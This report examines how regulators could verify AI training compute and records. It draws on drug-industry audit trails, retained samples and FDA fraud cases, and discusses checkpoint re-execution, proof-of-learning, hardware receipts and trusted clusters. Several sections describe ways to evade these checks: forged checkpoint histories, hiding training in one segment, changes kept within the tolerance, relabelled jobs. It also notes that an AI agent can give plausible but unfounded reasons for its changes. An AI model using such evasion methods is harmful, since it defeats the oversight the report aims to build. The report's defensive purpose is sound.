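The principle of independent administrators would apply to agents almost unchanged. An agent that can launch a run should not be able to edit that run's log, switch logging off or give itself new permissions. The scheduler or a separate logging service should record what the agent did. The agent can add its reason for a change, but a reviewer should treat that reason as an unverified claim, because a model can generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its action.

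The European draft requires the audit trail to capture all manual user interactions. That wording would need to change for training records, because a change made by an AI agent is arguably not manual. The rule should cover every departure from the approved run plan, whether a person or a program made it.

### Trails that are too long to read

The measurements logged during a training run are data, and the audit trail would contain only changes to them and to the settings. If software recorded 20 measurements at each of 625,000 steps, the log would contain 12.5 million values. The audit trail for a three-week run that people manage by hand might have a few hundred entries. Agents could raise this to many thousands, and engineers could then object, with some reason, that nobody could read the trail.

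Drug regulators don't expect firms to read every entry either. The draft Annex 11 says that reviewing every entry may not be effective and encourages firms to use software tools. The 2021 guidance allows review by exception, in which reviewers concentrate on unusual or unauthorised actions. It also says that if a system's permissions prevent anyone from changing a setting, reviewers may not need to examine the related trail in detail. The FDA lets firms decide, based on risk, how often to read routine entries, such as an instrument's operating status. The draft Chapter 4 would let automatic reports on a validated, continuously monitored process contain only summaries and exceptions.

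For a training run, software could flag every deletion, every change to the tokens per step or the dataset list, and every change to the audit trail's settings. It could also compare the time stated in each entry with the time the server received it. This would expose a false run whose entries were timestamped across three weeks but uploaded in ten minutes.

Reviewing entries at random would not be enough. If a trail has 1,000 entries and one is a false correction, a random sample of 100 has a 10 per cent chance of including it. With five false corrections, the chance of finding at least one is about 41 per cent. If the engineer changed the tokens per step, a filter for changes to that setting would find all five. But engineers may learn what the filters cover and alter something else, so there is good reason to follow PIC/S and use both random and targeted reviews.

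Reviewers should also compare entries across runs. The drug company with the faulty AI tool found the problem only by comparing its sites. Similarly, each correction to a token count might come with a believable reason, and a reviewer would notice that one team's corrections had always lowered the total only after reading a year's worth of them.

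## Retained samples, stored checkpoints and repeated training segments

Locked storage and time stamps do not help if a developer's figure was false from the start. A drug firm's records can also be checked against the product, because the firm has to keep some of it. Section 211.170 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a reserve sample from each lot in each shipment of an active ingredient. The sample must be at least twice the amount needed for all the tests that check the ingredient against its specifications, except those for sterility and fever-causing contaminants. The firm generally keeps it for as long as the ingredient's records. The section also requires reserve samples of each batch of finished medicine.

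If an inspector doubts a batch record that gives a strength of 10 milligrams per tablet, a laboratory can test the retained tablets. The retained sample is twice the amount needed for the tests, so the laboratory can repeat them if the firm disputes the result.

The value of a sample depends on who picks it and who holds it. For biological products such as vaccines, a rule reproduced by FindLaw requires manufacturers to select samples at random, so they can't set aside only the best vials. Under other rules, a facility that runs a study of how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream, often to compare a generic with the original, should keep samples of what it gave the volunteers. According to FDA's *Retention Samples*, missing samples are among the most common problems investigators find when they inspect these facilities.

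### Repeating part of a training run

A stored checkpoint is the closest thing an AI developer has to a reserve sample. Unlike a retained tablet, it can be used to repeat the production that came after it. An engineer can load the checkpoint, rerun the training that followed, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

This kind of check is called re-execution, and it usually has five steps:

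1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and gives an outsider their hashes. It also commits to the code, the settings and the order of the training data.
2. A verifier then picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints.
3. For each segment, the developer supplies the data and the starting checkpoint, including the optimizer's state. The verifier checks them against the hashes.
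4. The verifier loads the checkpoint and repeats the recorded training steps.
5. The verifier compares the new weights with the developer's next checkpoint. They should agree within a small tolerance.

The developer has to commit to its stored checkpoints before the verifier chooses which training segments to repeat. Otherwise, the developer could run only those segments honestly and invent the others. The last checkpoint should also match the model that customers use, or the developer could present the genuine training history of a smaller model.

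Re-execution would probably expose the engineer who changed the recorded tokens per step from 16 million to 12.8 million. A verifier who repeated any segment with the smaller number would calculate different updates and end with different weights. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar mismatch, in which a company hired to train a model secretly skipped part of each batch of examples, and detected it in every case tested.

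### From stolen models to hidden training

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that a verifier choose which transitions between checkpoints to repeat, and noted that checking fewer of them saves effort but gives less assurance. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) developed a full procedure, mainly to settle disputes over stolen models, since a thief may have the final weights but lacks the training history that led to them. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and repeats the largest moves, where a forger's shortcuts should be easiest to see. The procedure was meant to make forging a history at least as much work as training the model.

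Other researchers soon found forgeries that took less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes several. A forger can choose starting weights that look random but are close to those of the stolen model. They can add calculated noise to the training examples so that each update moves the weights towards the stolen model's. They can also join the beginning of one run to the end of another and invent checkpoints in between to disguise the jump.

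Unlike the thief, who invents training that never happened, a developer near a regulator's compute threshold may want to hide training it really did. This is harder to detect, because the developer has genuine checkpoints and can use extra compute to disguise the record. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, defined this problem and left it open.

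Choi and colleagues proposed a partial solution called proof-of-training-data. The developer calculates its random seed from the hashes of all its training data, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes a single example in the declared dataset, the order changes completely and no longer fits the checkpoints.

They also found that a model briefly memorises the text it has just trained on, so its loss on that text is unusually low at the next checkpoint and then gradually rises. A verifier can look for this pattern by running the model on a little of each segment's data, without retraining. In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, 1 per cent of the data was enough to expose invented checkpoints and estimate how much declared data the developer had skipped. The new tests used about 1.3 per cent of the original training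 compute, not counting any repeated segments.

The memory test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't have the text to test. Hiding extra data is the more important deception for a compute threshold. Repeating the training segment did detect it in one experiment, where Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 per cent of data from a different source to a single segment and the difference in the weights was visible. They concede that someone who added a modest amount of data to only a few segments could escape detection.

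Their seed also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The training data don't exist until the model generates them, so nobody can fix their order in advance. A developer could save the attempts and let a verifier repeat the updates based on them. Showing that the model generated those attempts would be harder, because a tiny numerical difference can change one word and then everything after it. This difficulty matters more as developers use more of their compute for training after the main run.

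### Why honest reruns differ

Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can affect the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 after each addition and finishes with 1.00. In a large training run, thousands of chips combine their partial results, and the order can vary with the type of chip, the software and the timing. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences grow.

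Jia and colleagues measured how far repeated training departs from the original on a small image classifier. On their scale, 1 is the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. The error was about 0.001 when they repeated single steps, and about 0.96 when they repeated the whole run of 78,000 steps from the same start and with the same data order. Verifiers therefore compare short segments, because an honest developer that repeated its entire run could end up with what looks like an unrelated model.

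Software can force chips to add numbers in a fixed order. This reduced the error for the whole run to 0.57, but it slowed the training and lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than a percentage point. It did not help with a larger classifier.

Choi and colleagues use a measure that takes account of how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = distance between the repeated and recorded end weights ÷ average distance that the two runs moved from the start

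If both runs moved the weights by 100 units and ended half a unit apart, the relative error would be 0.005. To set the tolerance, a verifier can repeat honest segments on several kinds of chip and measure how much the results vary. Longer segments generally need a looser tolerance because errors have more time to grow.

A loose tolerance lets a cheat make changes that pass the check. Su and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the limit and kept every change just inside it. The attacker could evade proof-of-learning in at least one setting and change the model's answers to chosen questions. Their own method compares gradients (the calculated directions and sizes of the updates) instead of weights. It defeated all the attacks they tried, but they exclude attacks on the optimizer's state.

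This weakness should matter less for counting compute than for finding hidden sabotage. A small change within the tolerance may be enough to plant a bad behaviour, but a fifth of a training run would be very hard to hide within a margin meant for rounding errors.

False alarms are probably a bigger practical concern. When Su and colleagues reused one limit across different datasets, settings and chips, it rejected honest work 0.055 per cent of the time on average and 1.1 per cent at worst. If the worst rate applied independently to each of 20 checks, an honest developer would have about a 20 per cent chance of failing at least one. A failed check should therefore lead to a second rerun and an investigation, as a failed drug test does, before anyone accuses the developer of fraud.

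### The chance of finding a false segment

Suppose a record has *n* segments, of which *m* are false, and the verifier repeats *k* of them at random. The chance of catching at least one false segment is:

P = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k) ≈ 1 − (1 − m/n)^k

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* segments from *n*. The approximation works when the verifier checks a small share of the segments.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) found that the approximate formula roughly matched results on very small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. It also tested whether false runs could be detected from logged statistics alone. When a fabricated log replayed genuine figures, none of the statistical detectors could tell it from a genuine log, and only repeating the training exposed it.

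In the earlier example, the developer trained on 10 trillion tokens but reported 8 trillion. With 16 million tokens per step and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the reported run has 500 segments. The table gives the chance of catching at least one false segment.

| False segments out of 500 | 5 checked | 20 checked | 50 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 65% |
| 50 | 41% | 88% | Over 99% |
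| 125 | 76% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Compute, as a share of the reported run | 1% | 4% | 10% |

Twenty segments would take about 270,000 chip-hours. A verifier with 512 chips of the same kind would need 22 days, slightly longer than the original run took on 16,384 chips. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing this work by having the developer repeat the chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints more often. The verifier then repeats only a small part of the segment.

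The first row shows how a developer could exploit random checks by removing the missing 2 trillion tokens from the record in one piece. The checkpoint before the gap would then appear to lead directly to the one after it. Only one of the 500 segments would be false, and 20 random checks would have a 4 per cent chance of finding it.

However, the weights would have moved as far in that one segment as they actually moved in 126 segments. The verifier can measure the distance between checkpoints with very little computation and repeat the segments where it is unusually large. If the developer spreads the hidden training over more segments to make each jump smaller, random checks become more likely to find one, so the verifier should use both methods. A developer might still hide a jump near the end of training, when updates are usually small, or misreport the learning rate to make the jump look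 normal.

### Storage and a sampling schedule

The example model has 200 billion parameters. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each parameter. If each weight and each average takes four bytes, a full checkpoint is 2.4 terabytes. The run really had 625 segments of about 49 minutes, so the developer would need 1,500 terabytes to keep a checkpoint for every segment. The training data would add only about 40 terabytes, at four bytes per token.

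At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing the checkpoints would cost $30,000 a month, or $3.6 million over the ten years that signatories of the EU code keep documentation. The training itself would cost about $17 million at $2 per chip-hour. Storage would therefore add about a fifth to the cost of the run, and few developers would willingly pay that much to keep files that may never be used.

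Developers could save training evidence less often. In tests on a Qwen3 language model, Su and colleagues kept evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step. This cut storage by a factor of 1,996, and none of the attacks in the tests succeeded. The tests covered further training of an existing model, so pre-training may need shorter intervals.

Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage by choosing the segments during training. After each pass through the data, the trainer commits to its checkpoints, and a random draw determines which segments it must keep and which it can delete. In their tests, this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

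A large developer could adapt this to a daily schedule:

- Each day it would send an outsider one hash that covers all of that day's checkpoints, about 29 in the example.
- The outsider would then draw one segment at random. The developer would keep both ends of it, with the data and code needed to repeat it.
- The outsider's software would measure how far the weights moved in every segment, and the developer would also keep the one with the largest move.
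- The developer would keep the starting weights, the final checkpoint, and checkpoints from before and after any restart, rollback or change of dataset.

Over 22 days, the first draw would keep 44 checkpoints and the largest moves would add another 44. With ten more for the start, the end and any changes, the checkpoints would take up about 235 terabytes. Storing them for ten years would cost around $560,000, or 3 per cent of the cost of the run. If a tenth of each day's segments were false, the random draws alone would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. The draws should continue until the last day, because a developer that knew they had finished could safely falsify the remaining segments.

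The reruns shouldn't wait ten years. Unlike retained medicine, which can deteriorate, a checkpoint stays the same for as long as someone maintains the storage. But the verifier also needs suitable chips and compatible software, which may be hard to find after a few years. A regulator could repeat a few segments within months and keep the rest for any later dispute.

### Checking without taking the weights away

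Repeating a training segment requires the weights, data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes using a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside network connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the files. Later, the developer loads the files onto the cluster, which checks them against the hashes and repeats the chosen segments. The verifier learns whether the segments passed but never sees the files.

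Both sides would need to inspect the machines, and the verifier would have to choose or approve the software. The cluster would also need chips that can repeat the developer's work, which would be hard to obtain if the developer uses its own design. The developer could lend some of its chips, but the verifier would then have to trust hardware that the developer had controlled.

Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which clients repeat blocks of training inside such environments. The clients check the recorded data against hashes and compare the results within a tolerance. Several environments can check different blocks at once. Su and colleagues caution that AI work on this hardware can still be attacked through the host machine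 or the processor's internal behaviour.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose doing much of the checking during training. Their software takes a fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats a few randomly chosen updates. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, it increased training time by up to 19 per cent and memory use by up to 11 per cent. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter disguised software running on its own machines. That is a lot to assume about a large AI company with skilled engineers and a strong reason to cheat. A 19 per cent delay would also add four days to the 21-day run, and Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

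Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the machines. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes generating a proof for each training step, tied to hashes of the weights before and after the step, and combining these proofs into one for the whole run.

The difficulty is that proving an update is slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. At the same rate per parameter, one update of the 200-billion-parameter model would take more than five hours to prove, compared with about three seconds to perform. Larger batches would probably widen the gap.

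### Training that the checkpoints do not cover

A developer can pass every rerun and still under-report a model's compute, because reruns check only the training history the developer declares. If the developer trained a second model in secret, the verifier has no declared segments of that training to rerun. Similarly, a verifier can confirm that a model trained on a synthetic text without learning how much compute another model used to write it.

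An undeclared parent model is easier to detect. Jia and colleagues require a run to start either from random weights or from a model with its own proof, so that the proofs form a chain. They test whether the starting weights look statistically random. Their small classifier failed this test after about seven training updates, and the larger one failed after a single update. A developer therefore couldn't present an unaltered base model as a random start, though it might be able to disguise one. The seed in Choi and colleagues' scheme would make that harder, because the verifier could use it to generate the expected starting weights.

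To find undeclared runs, Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would examine chips at random and ask the developer for the training history behind each hash. In one of Shavit's calculations, a company has 100,000 chips that each save a hash about once every ten days. Inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that used twice a limit of roughly 10^25 FLOP. They would also need a complete list of the company's chips, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

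### Receipts from the chips

Hardware could instead count the operations as they happen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign its reports.

The second processor would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, such as a piece of the weights, recording how much computation had gone into it. The next chip would add its own computation to the total and pass the receipt on. Anyone with the final model's receipt could trace the total back to the random starting weights. To keep the exact figure secret, the devices could report only that the model took less than a certain number of FLOP.

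A single running total would count some work twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example in which one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds this total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000. The report proposes listing each chip's contribution separately and keeping the highest figure seen for each. A log of a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips normally exchange. The same method would prevent double counting when a developer merges two models that share a base.

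A developer could try to erase a checkpoint's history by taking it out of the system and bringing it back disguised as training data. The report suggests that an auditor inspect incoming data and sign its hash. Alternatively, the devices could accept only data that someone had registered months earlier, which would make building a large run from several smaller ones very slow.

The resulting count wouldn't always match the legal one. To save memory, chips often repeat calculations during training instead of storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which a developer declares 10^25 FLOP but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The receipt would record the higher figure, while the Commission's formula based on parameters and tokens would give the lower one. A receipt for text from a teacher model could also include the teacher's own training, which the Commission leaves out. The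 receipts could undercount too, because the Commission counts some discarded samples, while the receipts could omit failed attempts at synthetic data if the chips that made them never sent anything on.

Receipts for one model also provide no information about chips that produced no receipt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes comparing the chip-hours on all of a developer's certificates with the total its chips could have supplied, much like the ledger described earlier.

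Parts of this technology already exist. Developers routinely save checkpoints, and researchers have repeated training segments in experiments, though Liu and Sharma's largest model was only a hundredth the size of the one in the example. Some AI chips can encrypt their work and sign a statement of what software they are running. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that the tamper-proof enclosure and the chain of receipts had yet to be developed, and they expected early versions to need occasional physical inspections.

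## How falsified drug records were made and detected

FDA investigators have uncovered a good deal of false record-keeping without tamper-proof hardware. In six well-documented cases between 2005 and 2026, they found problems by comparing records, noticing something suspicious on site or hearing from an employee. Two of the cases ended in guilty pleas, while the FDA described others only as discrepancies or poor control of data.

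### Two frauds that insiders reported

Able Laboratories made generic medicines in New Jersey, including heart drugs and painkillers. From about 1999 to May 2005, staff in its quality control laboratory falsified test results. One purpose was to win more FDA approvals, according to *United States of America v. Dilip Patel*, the Department of Justice's criminal charge against one of the laboratory's managers. Able's sales rose from about $54 million in 2002 to over $103 million in 2004, according to a complaint by the SEC (2007), the American securities regulator. Able attributed most of this growth to new products that the FDA had approved.

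The basic method was "testing into compliance", which meant repeating a failed test until it passed. For atenolol, a heart drug, at least 85 per cent of the drug in a tablet had to dissolve within a set time. The FDA's list of objections (2005) included a tablet with an original result of 30.9 per cent, which Able had reported as 102.8 per cent. According to *How Able Are You?* (LCGC Europe, 2007), by the consultant R.D. McDowall, analysts usually began by reprocessing the existing data. If that failed, they retested the same sample, and if that failed too, they took a new one.

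Laboratory staff sometimes changed the recorded weight of the sample. A laboratory calculates strength by dividing the amount of drug it finds by the weight of the sample, so a lower weight gives a higher strength. In one case an analyst kept changing the weight until a result of 89.9 per cent became 95.9 per cent. An entry about 6 per cent below the true weight would have been enough. Staff also cut and pasted the headings on printed chromatograms so that a reviewer would see the samples in an unbroken sequence.

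The false records helped Able drop a safety check. In March 2004, it asked the FDA for permission to stop testing whether the powder for a painkiller was evenly mixed. It submitted passing results and left out the failures, including a sample with 238.5 per cent of the intended amount of one drug. The FDA agreed in September.

Senior staff directed much of the falsification. The Department of Justice charged that in late 2004 Shashikant Shah, who ran quality control, told a supervisor to have test results falsified, and the supervisor passed the instruction to a chemist. According to the FDA order *Shashikant Shah* (2012), he also directed false entries in chemists' notebooks for a lithium drug that the FDA approved in 2003. The order barred him for five years from working for firms with drug applications. By August 2007, six people from the quality control department had pleaded guilty.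 Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) quotes prosecutors describing a "secret project, directed by the highest levels of the company".

The fraud came to light after a newly hired chemist found a bottle of tablets that failed a shelf-life test and took it to a manager. Princeton Info's *Able Laboratories Turns Toes Up*, which summarises a newspaper investigation, reports that the manager and three executives then told the FDA about the fraud. The executives had joined Able to open a new factory.

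FDA investigators spent two months on the inspection. They could compare the electronic results with the paper reports because Able's chromatography software had kept every reprocessed result under a separate identifier. Able's quality unit could have made the same comparison, but it had reviewed neither the electronic data nor the audit trails. The log of laboratory notebooks also had large, unexplained gaps in its numbering.

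Able stopped shipping its products on 19 May 2005, and its share price fell by 75 per cent that day. It recalled all 3,184 batches, filed for bankruptcy in July and never resumed operations. Shah received an 18-month prison sentence, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Ranbaxy was a much larger company, based in India. Dinesh Thakur, a director who managed its research information, discovered false data and reported it to its managers. When they failed to correct the problems, he left in 2005 and went to the American authorities. He sued in 2007 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person report fraud against the government and keep a share of the money recovered. According to Stein Mitchell (2013), the law firm that represented him, he alleged that Ranbaxy had backdated tests and submitted data for tests that nobody had performed.

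The firm had an interest in presenting Thakur's case strongly, but Ranbaxy later admitted much of it. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) reports that it admitted selling adulterated drugs from two Indian factories and making false statements to the FDA. It also acknowledged incomplete testing records. According to Getnick Law's *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*, the company kept distributing an acne drug for thirteen months after the drug failed a stability test.

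Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS-OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013) reports that about $49 million of the total went to Thakur. Even with his help as an insider, the guilty plea came eight years after his first report to the authorities.

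### Machine records that contradicted the staff

Analysts at Interpharm Praha, a Czech maker of active ingredients and finished medicines, could delete chromatography results, alter peaks, and add or remove samples without permission. The software logged what they did. The FDA had apparently received no tip-off when its investigator opened an audit trail with 8,906 entries in October 2015. *Interpharm Praha A.S* (2016), the FDA's warning letter of 18 October, counts at least 1,441 deleted results, 3,643 manual integrations and 194 altered sets of samples. These 5,278 changes make up 59 per cent of the entries.

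In a manual integration, the analyst sets by hand where a peak begins and ends, as in the earlier example of the altered impurity result. This can be done honestly. ECA Academy's *Comprehensive Data Manipulation*, a trade article on the letter, suggests that Interpharm did it partly because the software could not measure the peaks correctly. The 3,643 integrations should therefore not all be counted as fraud. But Interpharm had no procedure governing such changes and allowed them without adequate justification, so nobody could tell which were legitimate corrections and which were falsifications.

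The staff did not hide any of this, and they told the investigator that such changes were common. The changes misled Interpharm's own quality unit, which had not seen the deleted results, or certain unmeasured peaks that could have been impurities, when it decided whether to release batches. Interpharm restricted its analysts' access to the software, but the FDA wanted evidence that the restrictions worked and warned that it might refuse the firm's products at the border.

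Apollo Health and Beauty Care, a Canadian company, made over-the-counter medicines, including some for children, for other firms. Its operators made entries in batch records, and the equipment's control panel recorded data separately. In August 2019, an FDA investigator reviewing Apollo's inquiry into a failed batch compared the two. An operator had recorded doing one step at a particular time, but the panel data showed that the equipment was not running then. FDA's warning letter, *Apollo Health And Beauty Care, Inc* (2019), blacks out the step.

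Apollo's quality unit acknowledged that operators did not treat the product as the batch record indicated. The FDA wrote of "discrepancies" and did not accuse anyone of lying, but Pink Sheet did in its headline, *Human-Machine Interface Ratted On Apollo Workers Who Fibbed Batch Data*. The operators may have written down what the instructions called for, out of habit, instead of what they did.

Apollo offered to compare a random selection of batch records with the panel data. The FDA found this inadequate because the company had not committed to finding out how far the problem went or what had caused it. The agency had put the firm on import alert a week before sending the letter, and it closed the case in July 2022. Redica Systems, which sells data on drug inspections, notes that investigators had made this kind of comparison before, at first with laboratory data and increasingly with electronic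 records from the factory floor.

### What investigators found on site

Global Calcium makes active ingredients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. On the morning of 29 July 2024, FDA investigators noticed several Excel files on a computer in a production office, including one called "Planning June-2024". When they returned the next day to read the files, they were gone. Chapman, who writes about inspections for Redica Systems, quotes the investigators' findings that the files had contained plans for fabricating batch records and that the head of production had deleted them the evening before.

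The firm's surviving records also contradicted each other. Batch records and equipment logs showed workers making two different ingredients in the same equipment at the same time. In its warning letter of 16 January 2025, *Global Calcium Pvt. Limited* (2025), FDA says the company admitted that its head of production had ordered false manufacturing records so that it could claim incentives tied to production at a particular plant. The company said staff had deleted the files to "avoid unwanted conversation" with the investigators.

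Global Calcium told the FDA in an assessment that its products were unaffected. The FDA rejected the assessment because it relied partly on the same untrustworthy records. The agency had put the company on import alert in December, and now asked for a full reconciliation of three years' production for the American market.

Investigators went back in January 2026. The FDA's (2026) two sets of observations from that visit, which are not a final decision, show how the investigators tested the new records. Staff had signed for water samples from a room with a biometric lock. The lock's log did not show some of these employees entering on the dates they gave, though each told the investigator that he always used the panel and worked alone. One entry listed an employee as collecting a sample at 11:06 on 9 January, but the log showed a different employee entering the room at that minute. One man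 may have signed for another's work, but the record would still be false about who did it. The investigators also checked plates of bacteria that a microbiologist had just read, and found colonies he had not counted. The trade site Pharma Now (2026) reports that the FDA has closed the 2025 letter, with the usual warning that it may act again.

At Tentamus India, a laboratory in Hyderabad that tests medicines for other companies, the investigator arrived in August 2025 to see staff trying to remove two large garbage bags. The bags contained torn chromatography results, lists of numbers, and spreadsheets from a study meant to show that a test for impurities worked. The official record of that study contained only handwritten values. FDA's *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026), the warning letter of 3 March, describes several other finds:

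- Staff wrote procedures, observations and results in personal diaries, which the laboratory did not control or keep.
- Five maintenance forms were blank except for a signature and date in the box for the person who had done the work.
- The investigator watched the laboratory manager sign records on 14 August and date them 6 March.
- In September 2023, the laboratory had reported a sample's bacteria as "Too Numerous to Count". It later issued two revised reports giving the same sample a pass, with nothing on file to justify the change.

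Tentamus had also denied using a certain internal audit form. Eight completed copies turned up in a stack of papers in the microbiology manager's office, and the manager said senior management had told him not to give the investigator any details about audits.

Tentamus replied that the torn documents and the bacteria sample had nothing to do with drugs for the United States, and that the customer had asked it not to investigate failures because the testing was only for information. The FDA answered that the laboratory used the same procedures, equipment and practices for all the products it tested. The agency demanded a review of the laboratory's failed tests since 2022. It also treated the drugs Tentamus had tested as adulterated, partly because the firm had limited the inspection. FDA investigators had also cited the firm for late record-keeping on earlier visits, but the manager still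 backdated records in front of an investigator.

### Five methods and their counterparts in AI training

These cases involve five main methods of falsification. The right-hand column of the table shows how each might apply to an AI developer. Its entries are inferences from the drug cases, because no regulator has published a comparable case about training compute.

| Method | Drug example | What an AI developer might do |
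|---|---|---|
| Testing until a pass | Able retested tablets and reported only the passes | Recalculate training compute until the total falls below a threshold |
| A second set of books | Tentamus staff kept unofficial diaries | Use one token count internally and give the regulator another |
| Backdating | The Tentamus manager dated a signature five months early | Write a run plan after the run, or upload a replacement log with the old dates |
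| Deletion | Global Calcium's head of production deleted planning files | Delete a run, an abandoned branch or the messages about it |
| Recording work never done | Global Calcium staff wrote batch records for activities that did not occur | Invent research jobs to use up chip-hours, or report a safety test that nobody ran |

Testing until a pass applies most directly to AI training records, because a compute estimate depends on assumptions that the developer can adjust. In the earlier example, 40 per cent utilisation gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 36 per cent the total is 1.08 × 10^25, and at 33 per cent it is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. An engineer who tried all three and reported the last would be doing much the same as Able's analyst did with the sample weight. The final report might look reasonable, so the developer should have to keep the rejected estimates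 and record why it rejected each one.

People who falsify records usually keep a second, accurate set when they need true information to do their jobs, and an inspector can use it. Analysts at Tentamus noted in their diaries how they had modified a test. AI engineers need the true token count to know when to lower the learning rate and when the run will finish, and their finance department needs to know what the chips cost. It would be hard to run a large cluster for weeks on false figures. An inspector should therefore ask to see the dashboards and spreadsheets that engineers use every day, and compare them with what the compliance staff have prepared.

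Backdating sometimes covers up negligence. The Tentamus manager may simply have forgotten to sign in March. But software can also make a false date look like an automatic one. In a letter to International Laboratories Corp, the FDA (2025) objected that analysts' user rights let them change the date and time of tests, as users of some experiment trackers can. Time stamps from an outside service would expose altered dates. The equivalent of the pre-signed maintenance forms, such as a script that automatically approves every change to a run in a manager's name, would go undetected because each approval would have the correct time even though nobody had reviewed the change.

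An AI developer can excuse deleted files more easily than a drug laboratory can. A laboratory has little reason to delete a test result, so it looked bad when Global Calcium's files disappeared overnight during an inspection. AI engineers often delete checkpoints to free up storage. A developer could make suspicious deletions easier to recognise by deciding before each run which files it will delete and when. An inspector could then ask about any file that disappeared early.

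The fifth method shows a difference between the two fields. Drug firms usually claim more work than they did, because the law requires them to test the product and clean the equipment. *FDA Warns Chinese OTC Drug Manufacturer for Falsifying Documents* (Brennan, 2019) describes a sunscreen maker whose managers admitted falsifying batch records and cleaning reports for an inspection. A developer near a compute threshold has the opposite motive, to record less training than it did. A drug investigator can start from a suspicious document and check whether the work took place, but someone investigating training compute may have to start from evidence of the work, such as a month of heavy electricity use, and check whether records of it are missing.

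A developer that had to account for all its chip-hours could still benefit from false entries. The closest parallel is Global Calcium, whose staff "falsely attributed" production in order to claim the incentives, much as a developer might attribute part of a training run to research. Global Calcium's records showed the same equipment in two places in the production schedule at once. A developer that relabelled a real job would avoid that mistake, because the chips would appear only once, under the wrong heading.

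AI developers are also required to do work such as evaluating a model and assessing its risks. They have the same motive to falsify records of that work as a drug laboratory does, and the likely frauds are the same. An evaluation report with plausible scores but no record of the model's answers would deserve the same suspicion as a drug test result with no chromatogram.

### Which traces would an AI developer leave?

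The most useful second traces of an event came from systems built for another purpose. Global Calcium installed a biometric lock to control who entered a room, and the people filling in the sampling register probably did not think of the lock as a record of their work. AI developers have many such systems. If a run record lists an engineer as reviewing a restart at 3:10 a.m., the login system should show that she was connected then.

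A second record is useful only if someone compares it with the first. Able's software saved evidence of the fraud, but the quality unit approved batches from paper records. Redica Systems' *Able Laboratories Inc.* lists 13 known inspections of one of the company's sites. One ended with a list of objections in February 2005, three months before production stopped, when the fraud was in about its sixth year. The listing alone does not show what the investigators examined.

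Global Calcium had introduced regular data-integrity checks by 2026, but the reviewers read only notebooks and logbooks. They checked whether staff recorded their work on time by looking at the times staff had written down. An AI developer's internal audit could easily have the same flaw if reviewers confirmed that every run record was complete and signed without opening the scheduler's logs.

Physical presence would probably help less with training records than it did at Tentamus, because the evidence is on servers, possibly in several countries, and could be removed without anyone carrying it past an inspector. An unannounced visit could still help, because the inspector could ask an engineer to open the team's dashboard before anyone had time to tidy it. The lesson from Global Calcium, where investigators waited a day, is to copy files on first seeing them. A regulator that asks for records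 by letter may give the developer several weeks.

Insiders exposed the two largest frauds. At Able, most of those who spoke up were newcomers, while many who knew more had reasons to stay silent. Nineteen of the chemists involved were on work visas and needed their jobs to stay in the United States, according to Princeton Info. The SEC alleged that Shah made over $909,000 by selling company shares while he knew about the false tests. Engineers at AI companies often hold shares too, and may also depend on work visas.

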